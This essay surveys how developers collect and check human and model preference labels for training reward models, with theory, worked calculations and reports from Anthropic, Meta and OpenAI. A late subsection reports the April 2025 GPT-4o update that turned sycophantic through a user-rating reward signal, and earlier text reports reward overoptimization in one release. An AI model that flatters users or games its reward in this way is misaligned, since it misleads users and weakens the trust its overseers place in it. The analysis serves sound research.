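Close pairs and failed prompts are both hard examples. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) work out when it is best to keep hard examples. They study a classifier that sorts items by the sign of a weighted sum of features. If each item is the difference between two answers' features, this is a simple reward model whose judge always gives the same pair the same label, and the hard items are pairs with nearly equal scores.

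When data are plentiful and a separate model judges difficulty almost perfectly, the best choice is to keep the hardest examples if the labels are excellent and the easiest if they are poor. For preference training, this suggests that people should label the close pairs and that a developer should trust model labels only on pairs with a clear winner. This division of labor is an inference, because the theorem covers only one labeler at a time.

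An experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, shows the same switch. A model was first trained on photographs with real labels, then it labeled a larger set itself and picked which ones to keep. It did better by keeping easy photographs after training on 160,000 real examples, but by keeping hard ones after training on 1.2 million. Over several rounds of self-labeling, training on all the labels made the model worse, while keeping only hard examples whose labels passed a check held its performance steady.

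*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives exact numbers for an ideal case with correct labels, a perfect judge of difficulty, and many more examples than features. With $N$ features, the best training set has only about $2N$ examples, all very close to the boundary between the two classes. With 50 features and 5,000 examples, the formulas give an error rate of about 0.23% when training on the best 100 examples and 2.4% when training on all 5,000. The perfect judge is unrealistic because it needs the correct scoring rule to identify which pairs are close to the boundary, and that rule is what the developer is trying to learn.

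With far fewer examples than features, the advice reverses. Dohmatob proves that it is then best to keep the easiest 54% if the judge of difficulty is perfect, and to keep more, up to the whole set, if it is not. Yang and colleagues got better results from close pairs, even though preference training might seem closer to this case because a neural reward model has far more parameters than labels. Their policy had already trained on 10,000 examples, so it may not have been short of data in the theory's sense, and it judged difficulty by its own unreliable margins. Neither theory covers those conditions, so the experiments on language models are the better guide to choosing pairs.

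Easy examples can also protect against a labeler with systematic errors. In Dohmatob's regression model, suppose the true weights and the labeler's weights both have length 1 but point 36 degrees apart. Training on all the labels gives a squared error of 0.38, however many there are. A developer who can identify and keep only the examples that lie furthest along the true direction can in principle lower the error to 0.04. The error falls toward that limit very slowly, because the excess shrinks with the square root of the logarithm of the number of examples per feature. With a million examples per feature, the leading terms of the formula still give about 0.26.

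### Whose preferences to ask about

People disagree, and a labeling model may predict some people's preferences better than others'. Since the error settles at $\delta(1-p)/p$, the people with the largest δ need the highest proportion of human labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of human labels among people. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, predicts each person's choice on every pair from a written profile. The developer replaces a fifth of those predictions with true labels and trains the policy on the mixture.

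To find the predictions worth replacing, the method asks three larger models the same questions. If $\hat p$ is the small model's probability that a person prefers answer A, and $\hat\mu$ is the larger models' average, the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is

$$s=\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$

A prediction of 50% always scores 0.25. A prediction of 95% scores 0.05 if the larger models agree with it, and 0.81 if they put the probability at 10%. The method therefore finds confidently wrong predictions that a search for close pairs would miss, unless the larger models make the same mistake. If all the models overrate long answers, for example, the score stays low and no person corrects the error.

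The method then multiplies the score by two priorities, which let a developer give more weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly. In the main experiments, members of a chosen tenth of the population had twice the weight of everyone else.

When true labels replaced a fifth of the predicted ones, the method cut the average squared error in one dataset by 47%, with everyone weighted equally. Replacing the predictions closest to 50% cut it by 27%, and replacing a random fifth cut it by 20%, as expected. Policies trained on the method's mixture of predicted and true labels recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement from true labels on every pair, compared with 40% to 49% when the most uncertain predictions were replaced. That full improvement was small, since the figures imply that true labels on every pair improved the policy's predictions by only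 one or two points.

Prioritizing particular people mattered much less than finding the errors. When the researchers doubled the weight of the chosen group, a tenth of the population, and did not favor poorly represented people, that group received more than a third of the labels. The accuracy of its training labels rose by 9 to 10 points, while average accuracy fell. But after policy training, changing the priorities moved each outcome by no more than 0.13 points in the two datasets where this was tested. Switching from random or uncertainty-based selection to the researchers' method gained at least 0.37 points.

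The "people" were written profiles with synthetic preferences, and the researchers revealed labels that already existed. They also chose all the labels in one batch from fixed predictions, so the study does not show whether the method keeps working as the policy changes. A small test with human raters was encouraging. Thirteen raters, who did not know which policy had written which answer, ranked four policies' answers by how well they suited the profile. The average rank was 2.30 for the proposed method, 2.31 for a policy with all true labels and 2.75 for random choice. The fully labeled policy came first more often than the proposed method, 38% of the time compared with 27%.

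### Training or checking

Labels that are useful for training may not show whether the labeling model is getting worse, so a developer can have both people and the model judge a random sample of the new pairs in every round. The share on which they agree estimates how well the model labels the whole batch, including pairs that nobody thought were difficult.

Agreement can also fall when the labeling model has not changed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a perfect judge agrees with a person 73% of the time if the better answer leads by one point, and only 62% if it leads by half a point. If the policy's answers became similar enough to halve a one-point lead, agreement would fall by eleven percentage points. To tell the two causes apart, the developer can have two people judge some of the pairs. If people also agree with each other less often, the pairs have become harder. The labeling model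 can also judge the same set of old human-labeled pairs each round, as long as those pairs are kept out of its training data. If its agreement with the old labels falls, the model has changed.

How many labels this takes depends on the size of the fall. Suppose agreement starts at 80%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 75%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two independent samples gives the number of pairs per round:

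$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.80-0.75)^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

At a dollar a label, the about 1,090 labels needed each round cost about $1,100, however large the batch. A developer who wants the same assurance for each of five groups of people needs that many labels for each group.

This test can miss a slow decline if the developer compares each round only with the one before. With samples of this size, the chance of detecting a two-point fall in a single round is about one in five. After four such rounds, agreement is down eight points, and a comparison with round one would almost certainly detect the fall.

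A sample of hard pairs cannot replace the random one. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are hard, and the labeling model matches human labels on 55% of them and 90% of the rest. Overall agreement is 83%, but a sample of hard pairs gives an estimate of 55%. If agreement on the easy pairs then drops to 84%, overall agreement falls by almost five points, while the estimate from hard pairs stays at 55%.

Reweighting can solve this if the developer knows each pair's chance of being sampled. Suppose people label 800 of 20,000 hard pairs and 200 of 80,000 easy ones. Each hard label then represents 25 pairs and each easy one represents 400, and a weighted average recovers the true 83%. The estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 1.7 points instead of the 1.2 that 1,000 random labels would give. For checking, the sample is about as useful as 470 random labels, but it also provides 800 hard labels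 for training. Reweighting can't correct the estimate if some pairs had no chance of selection, as when the developer always picks the pairs with the smallest margins.

Model labels can make a small human sample go further. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, uses a large number of model labels for a first estimate and a small number of human labels to correct it. Let $f$ be the model's label and $Y$ the human's, each equal to 1 if the judge prefers the new policy's answer to the old one's. With $N$ model labels and $n$ randomly chosen pairs that have both labels, the estimate of how often people prefer the new policy is

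$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)$$

Suppose the model prefers the new policy on 60% of 100,000 pairs. On a random 1,000 of them, the model also prefers it 60% of the time, but people prefer it only 52% of the time. Subtracting the eight-point difference from the model's 60% on the full set gives an estimate of 52%. If the model and the people agreed on 80% of the sampled pairs, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the human labels alone. That is the precision of about 1,290 human labels. At 90% agreement, the standard error would be about 1.0 points, the precision of roughly 2,600 human labels. At 70% agreement, the model's labels would add more noise than they remove, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone or give the model's labels less weight.

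Ding and colleagues apply a related correction to their training labels. Average results were similar with and without it, but it improved results for the people whose preferences the policy predicted worst.

A developer can use the same human labels for both checking and training by first recording how often the labeling model agrees with people on the random sample, and only then adding those labels to the training set. If the labeling model has already trained on them, its agreement with people on those pairs will be higher than on the rest of the batch.

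## What developers report from systems in use

Several companies that build chatbots have published how they bought human preference labels over repeated rounds. In their papers, real people judge the answers of large, changing policies, while most experiments only simulate this process. But the papers contain few controlled comparisons, because the companies were building products rather than testing the value of human labels.

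### Weekly labels at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about five weeks in which Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week. Crowd workers chatted with language models of 52 billion parameters and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In each round, Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the older ones, trained a new reward model on the whole set, trained a new policy against it, and gave that policy to the workers to judge. The labels accumulated across rounds, and all of them came from humans.

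The weekly rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to 96,000 older ones. Of the older comparisons, 44,000 covered the starting model's answers, and 52,000 covered answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16.

Workers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds, but those policies had trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with equal amounts of data. One reward model trained on the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. The two runs used the same settings, and workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

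So 30,000 labels on newer answers helped more than another 30,000 on old ones. The mixture kept 15,000 old labels, so the result doesn't show whether a developer could discard them. Wolf and colleagues tested that only with a simulated human. Half of the newer labels also predate the weekly rounds, so the advantage may not come from those rounds alone. Bai and colleagues say their pool of workers changed and probably got better during the project, so some of the gain may come from better judges.

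Human judgments became harder to predict as the policy improved. The final reward model matched 74% of held-out labels on the starting model's answers, 70% on answers picked by a reward model, and 67% on answers from the weekly rounds. If every pair had the same quality gap and the reward model were perfect, the Bradley-Terry formula would put that gap at 1.05 points for 74% and 0.71 points for 67%. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. The reward model was also trained on the fewest labels for the weekly answers, which could explain part of the decline.

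They worried that reinforcement learning would narrow the range of answers, so they gave workers policies from several stages of training at once. They also checked for overoptimization without buying more labels by splitting the older labels in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimizing a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. This test misses any error that both halves of the labels share, such as a preference for long answers.

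### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta collected 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the size of each batch. The batches grew as Meta hired more labelers and the labelers became faster. The table shows how this growth affected the accumulated set, and what share the newest batch would have had if all batches had been the same size.

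| Week | New comparisons | All comparisons so far | Share of the newest batch | Share with equal batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 21% | 10% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 18% | 7% |

Growing batches keep the reward model's training data fairly recent without discarding anything. By week 14, the first week's labels made up only 0.4% of the set. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, a set of this size would cost at least $1.4 million today.

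Meta collected labels every week because a reward model's accuracy can quickly fall on answers from a policy it has not seen. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set and trained reward models of several sizes on the growing training set. Accuracy was still rising with the last batches. This result supports buying more labels but does not show that they had to be for newer answers, because each batch added both more labels and newer answers.

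The final reward model for helpfulness predicted 63% of the held-out helpfulness labels. It was right on 81% of pairs where the labeler called one answer significantly better, and on 55% where the labeler saw a negligible difference or was unsure. Pairs with a negligible or unclear difference became much more common over the 14 weeks, as the policies improved and both answers were often good. A developer who buys the same number of labels every round will therefore probably get less information from each label in later rounds.

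*Llama 2* describes a case relevant to whether to replace old data or accumulate it, although the data were the policy's training answers, not preference labels. In each early version, the model wrote many answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the next version trained on those. The third version trained only on answers from the second. It got better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. From then on, Meta included the best answers from all earlier versions, and reports that this fixed the problem. Meta based these findings on an informal reading of the outputs and published no figures for them.

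Meta also had reason to check its model judges against people. GPT-4 rated the latest Llama 2 chat model above ChatGPT on more than 60% of prompts, and Meta's own reward models scored it higher even more often. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model 36% of the time and ChatGPT about 32%, and called the rest ties. Because the prompts differ, the gap can't be attributed to the judges alone.

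### Why the Llama 3 pipeline kept old labels and also dropped them

A year later, Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the reward model in each round trained on all the available human preference data, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. Meta says recent pairs better match the answers of the policy being trained.

The two kinds of training use an old pair differently. Suppose that in round one, people preferred a clumsy answer to a rude one, and that the policy in round six writes neither. The pair is still useful to the reward model, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the model learns that rudeness is worse without learning that the clumsy answer is good. Meta's reward model also had to score a wide range of answers, because Meta used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt when building its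 example answers.

The same pair is of little use for DPO, which would adjust the relative probability of two answers that the policy hardly ever writes. The pair may also do harm. Meta added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that raises the probability of the preferred answer, because DPO tends to lower it. On the old pair, this term would push the policy toward the clumsy answer, which is worse than what it now writes. Meta does not make this argument, but it follows from the form of the loss.

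So a developer can keep adding labels to the judge's training data while replacing the labels used to train the policy. This is consistent with the DICE experiments, in which Zephyr sometimes improved when its DPO data included original pairs. DICE had no separate reward model, so the old labels could influence the judge only through the policy's training data. Meta describes its split as a practice but did not publish a run that trained both the judge and the policy on all the labels.

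Meta's labelers rated the strength of each preference on four levels, and training used only the pairs from the top two. If near-ties become more common in later rounds, as they did for Llama 2, the developer pays for more labels that it then discards. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful pairs were those that the policy scored closely. A pair would meet both criteria if the policy scored its two responses closely but a person clearly preferred one.

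Labelers could also edit the answer they preferred or prompt the model to improve it, so some prompts had three ranked answers. With the edits, the data included answers that the policy had not written itself, which is one way to correct the scores of underrated answers that the policy no longer writes.

### Reward-model accuracy by batch in a production system

The most detailed recent account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared pairs of responses by how engaging they were. Each time a new batch of labels arrived, the researchers retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

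They then tested four successive reward models on four batches of labels from September to December 2024. In "static" labeling, annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation. In "interactive" labeling, they chatted with the character and judged each turn. The table rearranges the results to show the accuracy on each batch of the last reward model trained without that batch, the first trained with it, and the final model.

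| Batch | Labeling | Last model without the batch | First model with the batch | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | static | none | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| October | static | 57.2% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| November | static | 55.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| December | static | 61.9% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| September | interactive | none | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| October | interactive | 50.3% | 64.4% | 63.1% |
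| November | interactive | 51.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| December | interactive | 54.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

New labels raised accuracy on the batch they came from by 12 to 17 points. For interactive labels, accuracy started close to the 50% expected from guessing. Harder pairs cannot explain this low starting point, because a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs predicted their labels much better.

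Training on newer batches barely improved accuracy on older ones. From the first model trained with a batch to the final model, accuracy on the three older batches changed by −1.3 to +3.6 points, averaging +1.7. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The old labels also did no visible harm, since no retraining lowered accuracy on an earlier batch by more than two points. The team credits this partly to keeping its labeling guidelines nearly constant.

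The table doesn't show why the batches differed so much. The policy had changed between them, which is the usual argument for fresh labels. But the pairs also came from a changing pool of models and from prompts that rewrote responses, and a reward model may have learned which of these sources annotators preferred. That would raise its accuracy on one batch without helping on the next. The researchers filtered out pairs with large differences in length or emoji count, but this removes only the most obvious clues to the source. The table also omits batch sizes, so the gain per label is unknown. Every reward model was trained on all the earlier labels, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy on old batches a model would lose without them.

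Fresh labels did not prevent overoptimization. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised user engagement in week-long tests against the previous version, but version 12 cut one of the two main measures by 2.9% and left the other flat. Before its release, the reward model trained on user conversations had scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual win rate of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored it higher in only 43.7%. The company now treats disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%, a limit based mainly on this one failure.

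Some errors came from the prompts, and even perfect human labels would not have removed them. In one test, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of earlier versions, also raised the depth of engagement by 10.6%.

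### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

None of these systems went through the same rounds again with only model labels. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) is a partial exception. It compares an assistant trained to be harmless using AI feedback with versions trained on human labels for harmlessness. But the assistant had first learned to be helpful from human labels, so the comparison tests replacing only one kind of human label and does not show what would happen without any.

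Companies also choose what to publish. Lambert calls collecting human preference data one of the most opaque parts of training, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but a team new to the process may still be paying in the last weeks for comparisons of answers from a model it does not trust. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model.

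Teams with that experience have little reason to publish it, so the published cases probably make fresh labels look more reliable than they are. Version 12 is a rare example of a developer reporting a failure in detail. Lambert remarks that the balance of human and model labels in the newest commercial systems is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell how many human labels each round receives, or whether some rounds receive none.

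### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Ratings from users are the cheapest source of new human feedback, and they cover exactly the answers that the current policy produces. In April 2025 they contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become excessively flattering. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

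OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's view that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3 and the primary signal 0.7, the flattering answer loses by 0.1 points. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, it wins by 0.2 points, and policy training then makes flattery more common.

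*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem and that some expert testers found the model slightly off. According to the article, OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive ratings in tests with a small share of users. Users' reactions thus helped to train the model and then to approve it, so the user tests could not expose any bias those reactions had introduced in training.

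Nie and colleagues found similar faults when they tried to predict thumbs-up ratings for Meta's characters. Users often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which favored long answers over questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The prediction models learned to recognize the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood instead of the quality of the last response. Meta eventually used the predicted ratings only to help choose example answers, not for reinforcement learning.

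Comparisons of two answers avoid part of this problem. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(r+c)$, where $r$ is the answer's quality and $c$ is the user's mood. A model trained on thumbs-up data has to separate $r$ from $c$, and may credit a compliment for a good mood that was there already. If one person compares two answers at the same point in the same conversation, the mood cancels:

$$(r_A+c)-(r_B+c)=r_A-r_B$$

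The comparison does not remove a taste for flattery itself, because $r$ includes it.

### Raters who disagree

Even honest, careful raters often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Early in the project, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could shape the reward model. The workers also often preferred answers with broken links, presumably because few of them checked.

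In the final evaluation of Llama 2, three people judged each pair of responses. Meta measured their agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. This pattern matters most in late rounds, when a developer often compares two versions that differ only slightly.

To test how disagreement affects training, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model on only the pairs with a unanimous verdict and another on one randomly chosen label per pair. On unanimous test pairs, the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, compared with 66.8% for a baseline that had not trained on these labels. The two extra labels per pair therefore did not improve training, which fits with random errors averaging out.

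For testing, the extra labels were essential. Measured against single random labels, the same two reward models scored 59.0% and 60.2%, and the baseline scored 59.0%, so the improvement nearly disappeared. Suppose a reward model is right on a fraction $a$ of pairs, and a single rater gives the right verdict with probability $q$, independently of the model's mistakes. The measured accuracy is then

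$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

If $a$ rises by four points and $q=0.7$, measured accuracy rises by only $4\times(2q-1)=1.6$ points. Detecting a change of that size takes about six times as many pairs as with a perfect rater. Unanimous pairs are also easier than average, so the two test sets differ in difficulty as well as noise. Nie and colleagues caution that their result concerns how engaging a response is, and that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement in the training data too.

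### Labelers who consult a chatbot

A developer who pays for human labels may be getting some from a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used such models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted doing so. Nine respondents to the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

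These figures concern written answers, and the rate for preference labels could be quite different. Clicking on A or B takes less effort than writing, so there is less reason to cheat. But cheating is also harder to detect, because the researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on unusually fast completion or on the style of the text, and a click leaves no text to examine.

The damage depends on which model the labelers consult. In the earlier calculation for systematic error, with a human share of 10%, the error settles at 9δ. If a third of those "human" labels come from the developer's own latest model, the true human share is only 6.7%, and the error settles at 14δ. If they come from another company's model with a constant error of δ, the error settles at only 9.3δ, because that model's error does not grow from round to round.

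Model labels in the human data also weaken the checks. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the labeling model chose the new policy on 60% of pairs and people chose it on 52%. If a third of the people copied the labeling model's labels, the human figure would rise to about 55%, and the correction would remove only two thirds of the model's error.

Developers can cause the same problem by showing labelers the model's verdict to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labeling tasks. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, though they felt more confident, and their labels moved toward the model's. Models scored much higher against these labels than against labels from unassisted people, with increases of up to 0.56 on a 0-to-1 scale in some categories. A developer who wants independent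 human labels should therefore collect them before the labeler sees any model's suggestion.

Researchers in the survey who took precautions mostly used warnings and attention checks, and about a third of them disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues consider such measures easy to get around. Developers collecting preference labels can also compare each labeler's choices with those of popular chatbots. If two people normally agree on 65% of pairs, a labeler who agrees with one chatbot on 90% of them deserves a closer look.
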